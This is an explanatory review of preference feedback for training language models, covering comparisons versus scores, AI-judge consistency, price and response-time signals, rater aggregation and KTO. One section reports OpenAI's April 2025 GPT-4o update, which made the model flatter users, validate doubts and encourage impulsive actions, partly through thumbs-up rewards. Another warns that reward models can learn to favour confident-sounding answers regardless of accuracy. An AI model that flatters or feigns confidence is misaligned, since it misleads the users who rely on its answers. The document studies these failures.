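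Coarse scales do lose such differences. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its own comparisons, counting equal scores as a conflict if the comparison had a winner. The rate was 23% for a large Llama model and 37% for a small one. With a 100-point scale and probability-weighted scores, it fell to 15% and 29%. A Llama model trained on preferences derived from the finer scores also won more comparisons on a standard test, 24.2% against 20.9% with the five-point scores. Coarseness therefore explains some of the disagreement between the formats, but much of it remains on a finer scale.

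### Asking the same question fifty times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined whether an AI judge agrees with itself. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, evaluated two good answers to each of 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the answers in random order, and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

When an AI judge compared the same pair of answers repeatedly, an average of 13.6% of its verdicts differed from its most common one. For each judge, this rate was above 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs, while about a third of the pairs had no changes. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini.

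Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates differences that barely exist. This is plausible for the unstable pairs, but the small gaps aren't necessarily meaningless. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 has a standard error of roughly

√2 × 0.6 / √50 = 0.12

A gap of 0.36 is three times that. Some of the stable winners were probably slightly better by the judge's standards, and comparisons showed this in far fewer calls than scoring did. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so scoring each answer once couldn't have separated most of these pairs.

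Repeating the comparison helps, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeated verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Using three verdicts raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. Turning off the models' random sampling cut the rate of changed verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

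That study covers few tasks and two small models from one company, and its answers were chosen to be close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm. They had six newer models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. When they swapped the order, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in 80% of the text pairs. It did so in 96% of the pairs that teachers had placed furthest apart and 66% of the closest. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was consistent on only 22% of the pairs, yet its final ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as the ranking from GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%.

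When someone ranks texts from many comparisons, an AI judge's random errors cancel out, but a consistent preference for confident writing doesn't. If a reward model learns that preference from thousands of close pairs, reinforcement learning will make the chatbot sound more confident whether or not it is right.

### AI feedback in training

In 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced training on AI preferences alongside human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google later compared AI and human preferences directly. A large PaLM 2 model judged pairs of answers, a reward model learned from those judgments, and a much smaller PaLM 2 model was trained using the reward model's scores. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

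Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback (RLAIF) to those from the same model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time. For a version trained on human preferences, the figure was 73%. Compared directly, the two trained versions won equally often. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. To evaluate harmlessness, they asked people to judge each answer separately, because so many answers were equally safe that ranking them made little sense.

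The study also tried using AI scores directly as the reward, with no reward model. The small PaLM 2 model rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training. In 60% of cases, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on the same PaLM 2 model's comparisons.

That result favours scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Removing the reward model also removed its errors, including those that arise when the chatbot's answers change during training and stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. The small judge was also especially bad at comparing. On 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the answers were swapped, nearly always the second. The large model did this on 18% of pairs and usually chose the first.

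### Judges that reason first

Newer AI judges often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained such judges in both formats on the same 22,000 pairs of answers, built so that one answer in each pair was better. The comparing judge earned a reward for choosing the better answer. The scoring judge rated each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better answer got the higher score, so it learned to give absolute scores without ever seeing a correct one.

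The researchers tested the judges on questions with checkable answers and counted a comparison as right only if the judge chose correctly in both orders. The last column of the table is a further calculation in which each changed verdict or tied score counts as half right.

| Judge | Right | Changed verdicts or ties | Right, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, comparing | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
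| Small, scoring | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Large, comparing | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| Large, scoring | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the scoring judges are better by the strict measure. With half credit, the two formats are practically equal, which suggests that the scoring judges are no better at identifying the right answer and are only undecided less often. But for a developer who can make only one call per pair, a tied score at least shows the judge's uncertainty, which a single comparison would hide.

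Other results are mixed. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tested AI judges of generated videos. The best judge that compared videos agreed with people on 74% of pairs, more than any judge that scored them. The benchmark's developers still recommend scores for training reward models, because a score describes each video by itself. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies of mathematics and speech quality in which reward models did better with pairs, but it also cites the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, which were inconclusive.

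Reasoning doesn't always make a judge more consistent either. In *TrustJudge*, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave scores that conflicted with its comparisons in 59% of cases, compared with 30% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that asking GPT-4-Turbo for reasoning made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but made its preferences intransitive more often.

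### Intransitive verdicts and the cost of comparing

Munos and colleagues showed that a group's preferences can be intransitive because people have different tastes. A single AI judge can also give intransitive verdicts. Xu and colleagues compared answers from three chatbots at a time and found intransitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of prompts when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and on 21% to 23% when it was the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Sensitivity to the order of the answers explained much of this, but GPT-4-Turbo gave some intransitive verdicts even when order made no difference.

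If the judge can declare ties, most violations are milder than a circle. Suppose three answers have qualities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the judge detects only differences of at least 1. It will rate the second answer equal to both the first and the third, but prefer the third to the first. Studies count this as intransitive, although the judge has only failed to detect small differences. Almost all the violations Brocai and Becker found were of this kind, and virtually none were circles.

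Intransitive verdicts still affect leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots this way, using each in turn as the opponent. Only a fifth of the chatbots had the same rank in all 20 lists. Comparing every chatbot with every other solves this, but takes 190 pairings. To add a new chatbot to an existing leaderboard, they propose choosing each opponent based on the results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament. This takes about 5 pairings instead of 19.

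Giving each answer a single score avoids both problems. The scores always produce a consistent order, though it may be wrong, and the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Many current training methods generate a group of answers to each prompt and reward those that beat the group's average. A group of 16 needs 16 scores, but comparing all pairs in both orders takes 240 calls. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, gives this as a reason to use scores as the reward, though it still uses pairs to teach the reward model to tell similar outputs apart.

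### Fatigue, drift and private scales

Each call to an AI judge normally starts with the same model and instructions and no memory of earlier answers, so the judge doesn't tire or change its standards during a batch. Fatigue is therefore no reason to ask it for comparisons. Its standards can change if the provider updates the model or the developer rewords the prompt, but comparisons offer little protection against this. In Yagubyan's study, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons.

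Differences between generous and strict raters are a smaller problem with AI judges than with people, because one model can score everything. The problem returns when a developer combines several judge models, but standardising each model's scores should help, as it does with human raters. When a judge gives nearly every good answer a 9, standardising doesn't help, but probability-weighted scores or a list of specific criteria, as in rubric rewards, can separate some of those answers.

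Of the reasons for asking people to compare answers, the one that also applies to AI judges is that a small difference can be easier to see with both answers side by side. An AI judge may need the second answer to detect that the first left something out. But the second answer's more confident tone may also influence the judge. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, a confident tone still changed the verdict when they told the judge to consider only the formatting.

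## What does a binary preference leave out, and what does that cost?

A binary preference doesn't show whether either answer is good enough or how much the choice matters. Suppose one judge rejects an answer because it recommends a fatal dose of a drug, and another rejects an answer because of a misplaced comma. Both judges produce the same record. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked whether RLHF gives a choice about healthcare the same weight as a choice about food, and it does when it uses binary preferences and the standard loss.

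### The same choices, but a different best model

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models that differ on only three prompts. On one, model A gives safe medical advice and model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two, B corrects a spelling mistake and an awkward sentence that A leaves in. In a similar example from Whitfill and Slocum, avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2. With those values, A is far better overall, even though B wins two of the three comparisons.

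The values depend on what the model is for. A publisher who wants help with drafts of novels might care little about medical errors, since no reader will take a character's advice. The publisher's values here are hypothetical:

| Prompt | Better answer | Value to a health service | Value to a publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 100 | 0.1 |
| Spelling | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Awkward sentence | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
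| **Better model** | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.3 |

The health service and the publisher agree on every pair, so they would supply identical labels. A training method that uses only those labels must give both the same model, which will be wrong for one of them. This is essentially Whitfill and Slocum's proof that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. More labels wouldn't help, because the two would agree on those as well.

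The argument holds only if prompts conflict. If the developer could train a model with A's medical advice and B's style, everyone would prefer it, and comparisons would be enough to find it. To show that conflicts are common, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test pairs while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Overfitting or noise could also raise the loss on some pairs, so this is only weak evidence of conflict.

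### Can choice frequencies reveal strength?

How consistently people choose one answer over another measures how much they agree, which isn't the same as how much the choice matters. This distinction answers a defense that supporters of binary preferences can argue, that the Bradley-Terry model already recovers preference strength because it assigns a larger reward gap to more consistent choices. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice almost every time. If 99 out of 100 judges choose the better answer in each case, both improvements get a reward gap of ln 99, or about 4.6.

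The result is worse if the dangerous error is hard to spot. If 40 of the 100 judges miss a wrong dose and choose the dangerous answer, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, so the reward model gives the spelling correction more than eleven times as much weight as the correct dose.

Most pairs have only one label, so a reward model has to use labels on similar pairs to estimate how often people would prefer each option. This assumes that pairs that look similar matter to a similar degree.

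Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even perfect choice frequencies don't show how strong a preference is unless the developer also knows how frequency relates to strength. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B three times out of four. On the usual interpretation, A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. But people might instead choose in proportion to the answers' values, which would make A worth three times as much as B. The values could then be 3 and 1 or 300 and 100, and people would make the same choices.

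### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for strength directly, by training on the prices people would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If the price for a pair is w, the reward model minimises

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

With a price of 5, the loss is therefore lowest when the reward gap is 5, and it penalizes a gap that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow. The same loss works for DPO if r(better) − r(worse) is replaced with the difference between the two implied rewards. The method is guaranteed to find the preferred model if it has enough accurate prices and an extra dollar is always worth the same.

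The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these labels from five people, on pairs of answers taken from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public data. One labeller put a value of 6.34 on getting an explanation of data structures instead of the meaningless "#NAME?". In another label, getting a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family was valued at only 0.13. The labellers estimated, without being timed, that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing.

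In the most direct test, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. The whole difference came from 48 cases in which the methods selected different models. The price-based method was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. (These add up to more than 48 because either model counted as right when the labeller liked both equally.)

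This is good evidence that people can give useful information about how strong their preferences are. However, the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the gain.

The evidence from training an actual chatbot is weaker. The researchers trained one Mistral-7B model on the prices and another on the choices alone. On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on prices won 5.9% of the time and the other won 3.8%. Both lost nearly every comparison, so the result is weak evidence about competitive chatbots.

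They also checked how often each trained model favoured the answer that people had preferred in new pairs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Test pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Mainly a difference in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Mainly a difference in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

As the theory predicts, the price-trained model did better on important pairs and worse on style. But most of these figures are close to chance, and they depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the price-trained model's result on all pairs rose from 51.6% to 65.0%, while the other model's fell slightly to 50.0%. With a stronger penalty, both fell to 34.0%.

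In Whitfill and Slocum's study, a single person priced each training pair, and labellers agreed on only about 67% of a separate set of shared pairs. Nobody paid real money, although the study cites research in which stated and real payments didn't differ greatly. The results justify a larger trial, but they don't yet show that training on prices produces a better chatbot at a realistic scale.

### How much can a model lose?

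The impossibility proof shows that comparisons can select the wrong model, but not how bad that model might be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi address this with a simplified picture of training, in which a language model starts with m ways of answering and further training only decides which of them to use for which questions. The model can't tell every question apart, so it has to answer many questions in the same way.

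The example below follows theirs, with hypothetical numbers and labels. The model can't tell three questions apart, so it must choose one way of answering them all. The last column shows the total number of rivals each way of answering beats across the three questions.

| Way of answering | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
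| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The careful way has the highest total value, although it isn't the best on any one question. Standard RLHF chooses the direct way because it wins the most comparisons, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. No other rule could fix the problem using the same comparisons. If the careful answer to question 3 were worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, every comparison would come out the same, but the direct way would have the highest total value, 2 to 1.9.

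Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that this can happen with any starting model and any method that learns only from comparisons. For some set of values, the best model the developer could have trained beats the method's model by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m, even if people make unlimited comparisons without mistakes. If people choose answers in proportion to their worth, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to m, because the developer can't tell from the choices that some questions matter more than others.

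These are worst cases, with values chosen to make the method fail, and nobody knows what m would be for a real language model. The more useful result is that a few numerical judgements are enough to keep the loss within a fixed factor, since the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. People could give these judgements by flagging especially poor answers or by saying how large a preference is.

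The researchers suspect that comparisons discourage careful reasoning in particular. A model that stops to check and correct its work is slower on easy questions but more reliable overall. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, the researchers paired two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually chose the answer without backtracking. That choice is reasonable when both answers are correct, but many such choices could discourage a habit that is valuable across many questions. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices to see whether it made more mistakes.

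### Adding strength to the loss

Developers can keep pairwise comparisons and still record how strong each preference is. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language models, describes the best-known attempt. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used these grades in the margin loss that the Nvidia team behind HelpSteer2 later tested. With a margin of 1, the reward model has to score the chosen answer a full point higher to get the loss that a tied score would produce without a margin. Meta's researchers tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and large ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score:

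| Human label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins brought small gains, mostly on the clearest pairs. They also pushed rewards towards two extremes, which worried the researchers because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, and that most developers still reduce graded labels to a winner and a loser. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a study of reward-model training, found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave the best overall results of those it tested. The Nvidia team also found no benefit from a margin, though weighting pairs by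 strength of preference did help.

These results measure how often the reward model puts two answers in the right order. Recording strength is meant to get the size of the gaps right, and a model can improve at that without ordering any more pairs correctly, so the results don't show that strength is useless. The margins are also rather arbitrary, since nothing in the labels shows that "significantly better" should count for three times as much as "slightly better".

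Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make the same change to DPO. They subtract an offset based on the difference between the two answers' scores:

offset = α ln(score of chosen − score of rejected)

where α controls how much the offset matters. If α is 1 and the scores are 6 and 3, the offset is ln 3, or 1.1. If the scores are 5 and 4, the offset is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Unlike the loss for prices, this one never penalises a gap for being too wide.

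The offset helped most when data was scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO barely made a language model's output less toxic, while the version with an offset cut toxicity almost by half. With 10,000 pairs the two were closer. A program supplied the scores in that test, but Amini and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts using offsets based on human scores from 1 to 7. When GPT-4 compared the summaries of 100 posts, the offset version won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the writing. With only 100 posts, most of those results are too close to 50% to show a clear difference.

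### Response times

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, so a developer could learn about strength by timing them, without asking more questions. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves at random, but with a steady drift v towards the better option. The drift equals the difference in value between the two options. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary, b, and B when it reaches −b.

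The probability of choosing A is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The model also predicts the average time T, and the two together reveal the drift:

v = b × (P(A) − P(B)) / T

With a boundary of 1, and time in the model's own units, this gives:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 0.17 |

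It is hard to tell a difference of 3 from a difference of 6 by choices alone, because people are almost unanimous in both cases. But they take half as long to decide when the difference is 6. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses this relationship between response time and the size of the difference. It proves that a model can't always adapt to a new person's preferences from binary labels alone, and shows that adding response times removes this limitation.

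Real response times also depend on reading speed, the length of the answers and interruptions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss in which small errors in modelling the times don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times within each group of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator, instead of modelling them.

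Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank trains the reward model to make both reward gaps positive and the gap for the faster choice larger. It does this by applying the Plackett-Luce ranking formula to the gaps, with a zero at the bottom of the ranking:

P = [e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] × [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

where g₁ is the gap for the faster choice and g₂ the gap for the slower one. If g₁ is 1.7 and g₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.42. If the gaps are the other way round, it is only 0.17, so training favours the first arrangement. For a single choice, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. In tests with simulated choices and times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the ordinary method to reach the same accuracy.

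None of these methods solves a more basic problem. Response time shows how easy a choice was, and an easy choice may not be an important one. A reader can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need a minute to find a wrong dose. In this example, where the strength of a preference matters most, response times could therefore make the spelling mistake look more serious than the wrong dose.

### When people disagree

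Most datasets also combine choices from many people, usually without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 points. The average effect is

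0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

so the chatbot should mention the grants. But an answer that mentions them wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave them out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all pairs ranks options by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that each option wins. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from pooled choices, however many there are. The Borda count still ranks options by average value if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option. It gets the order wrong in the Pell Grants case because a minority cares about one option far more than everyone else does.

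The Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time and also beats C 60% of the time, while B always beats C:

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 |
| B | 70% | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, even though most people prefer A to both B and C. If C weren't among the options, A would get the highest score. The reward for a good answer can therefore depend on which bad answers are in the dataset.

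It also gives people a reason to lie. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a model in this way.

### Majority votes

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose a simple fix for cases like this. When several people judge the same pair, the developer trains only on the majority's choice. In the example, the labels become "A over B", "A over C" and "B over C". The reward model then ranks answers by the number of majorities they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule, so A comes first.

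With these labels, an answer that wins a majority against each other answer always gets the highest reward. Reducing several opinions to one bit discards information, but it restores this property, which many people expect of a fair vote. Xiao and colleagues add that most datasets already have at most one label per pair, which they think helps explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults.

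That explanation is less convincing than the fix. If one person judges each pair, the label is that person's choice, which may not be the majority's. In the example, there is a 40% chance that the person who compares A with B prefers B. The reward model's rankings will match the majorities in the recorded labels, but those may differ from the majorities in the population.

Majority voting also fails to help a minority with different needs, such as students who need a Pell Grant. If 80% of people prefer one response, the vote records only that preference, and the data no longer show that anyone disagreed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF still fails their test of fairness between groups with different preferences.

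A developer can instead try to detect disagreement and allow for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They used Anthropic's data, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. It also shows how often each agreed with people about which of two answers was more helpful:

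| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which lowers the scores of answers that one group of workers would like and the other would reject. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but reduced agreement on helpfulness by two points. If the developer knows which question each worker answered, it is simpler to train separate models, as Meta did for Llama 2. Predicting a range is more useful when nobody recorded the reason for the disagreement.

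### Does pooling scores work better?

Scores can solve the Pell Grant problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's scores converges on the average value, so a 20-point benefit to a few students can outweigh a 1-point benefit to many. This works only if a point represents the same amount of value for everyone.

The same property gives extreme raters more influence. If eight people give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, while two give A a 1 and B a 7, B has the higher average, 4.6 against 4.2, although 80% of the raters prefer A. This result is right if the two have noticed that A is dangerous and wrong if they are exaggerating to get their way, but the scores are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

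Standardising each rater's scores limits this influence, but it assumes that all raters have equally strong preferences overall. If a rater found all the answers much the same, standardising would stretch the small differences between their scores to match the spread of everyone else's.

Prices have a problem of their own, because rich people can afford to pay more. Suppose each wealthy student would pay $2 to avoid reading about Pell Grants, and each low-income student would pay $5 to see the information, which is all they can spare. The average is

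0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = −$0.60

so the chatbot would again leave the grants out. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this difficulty by treating their labels as estimates of what the developer wants, not as votes from the public. They also divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which corrects for generous labellers but makes the same assumption as standardising scores.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Cardinal information, which records how strongly each person prefers one option to another, can avoid this problem, but only if those strengths are comparable between people. Economists have argued for decades about whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. Lambert and colleagues note that, despite this disagreement, developers who train one reward model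 on many people's choices assume that preferences can be combined.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to try to make anonymous choices comparable. The simple formula for v doesn't work for a mixed group because it gives too much weight to people who decide slowly, so the paper derives a function w(t) that converts each response time into an estimate of preference strength. If each estimate is counted as positive when the person chose A and negative when they chose B, the average over everyone equals the group's average preference. Each person needs to make only one choice, and the boundary b can be estimated from the same data.

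The method beat learning from choices alone on simulated data and on real decisions between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The researchers haven't tested it on chatbot answers, since the standard datasets don't include response times. It also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a cautious person who reads both answers twice would appear to have a weak preference, however much the choice matters to them.

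## Where is absolute feedback used in training today?

Most of the absolute feedback in recent training comes from programs that check answers and AI judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. A popular website can collect star ratings or thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from its users for almost nothing, but training on them has proved difficult.

### Star ratings on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes a failed attempt at eBay to use 148,000 star ratings to improve translations of product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who hovered over a title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. They rated 69,412 titles, half of which got five stars.

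The translation program scored 28.4 BLEU before training and 28.2 after training with the ratings as rewards. The result was the same when the researchers assigned the ratings to translations at random, so the program had learned nothing useful from the ratings.

The shoppers' star ratings may not have measured translation quality at all. Three bilingual annotators scored 1,000 of the translated titles, and their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' ratings (−0.05). One title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase. But the annotators had written instructions and still barely agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12). Most product titles are strings of keywords, which seem hard to score.

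The researchers also trained the program to imitate only the five-star translations, and BLEU rose to 34.4. A random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and using every translation gave 34.5, so the program benefited from seeing product titles, whatever their ratings.

Shoppers' behaviour was more useful than their opinions. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues could check whether the title used the shopper's own words. One shopper searched for "candado" (a padlock) and got a title with "cerradura", another word for a lock. The researchers collected 164,065 clicks and rewarded the translation program for each word that matched the search. The share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% after training on the clicked titles without this reward. The reward was still absolute because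 it was based on one translation at a time, but nobody had to give a numerical rating.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time, so developers can easily ask them for a thumbs up or down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

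*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially judged that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

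A hypothetical example shows how adding a signal that predicts users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the added one, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60.

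The case is a warning about users' immediate reactions more than about absolute feedback. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Its usual measures in such tests include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

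Comparisons can also reward flattery. In *Preference Data*, Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases of preference datasets and asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers. Developers who hire raters can have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, but a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has nearly always written the prompt.

### KTO: learning from one answer at a time

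Thumbs also pose a technical problem, because direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a loss for single answers marked good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method has four steps:

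1. For each answer y to a prompt x, compute how much more likely training has made it: r = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). As in DPO, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model.
2. Estimate the reference point, z. Match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, compute r for these mismatched pairs, and take the average. If the average is negative, use zero.
3. Compute the value of the answer, which is v = σ(β(r − z)) if it is marked good and v = σ(β(z − r)) if it is marked bad.
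4. Minimise the loss λ(1 − v), where λ can give good and bad answers different weights.

Suppose β is 0.5, λ is 1 and z is 0.2, and training has made a good answer twice as likely. Then r is 0.69, v is 0.56 and the loss is 0.44, down from 0.5 before training, when r and z were both zero. If training had made such answers twice as likely regardless of the prompt, z would also have risen to 0.69 and the loss would still be 0.5. The loss on good answers falls only when training increases their likelihood more than that of answers in general.

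The weights are useful because people rarely give equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good answer 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one.

The reference point z brings back a weak form of comparison, between the change in one answer's probability and an average change, but no person has to compare anything. During each update, the algorithm treats z as a fixed number, so a good label always pushes the answer's probability up and a bad label always pushes it down. The size of the push is proportional to v(1 − v), which is largest when r equals z and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. KTO can therefore learn from two good answers to the same prompt by making both more likely, while DPO has to treat one of them as the loser.

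In one experiment, removing the reference point from KTO lowered its accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 53.5% to 49.5%, still well above DPO's 40.0%. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, though the large gain in mathematics was unusual. On a test of general knowledge, KTO scored 58.6% and DPO scored 58.2%.

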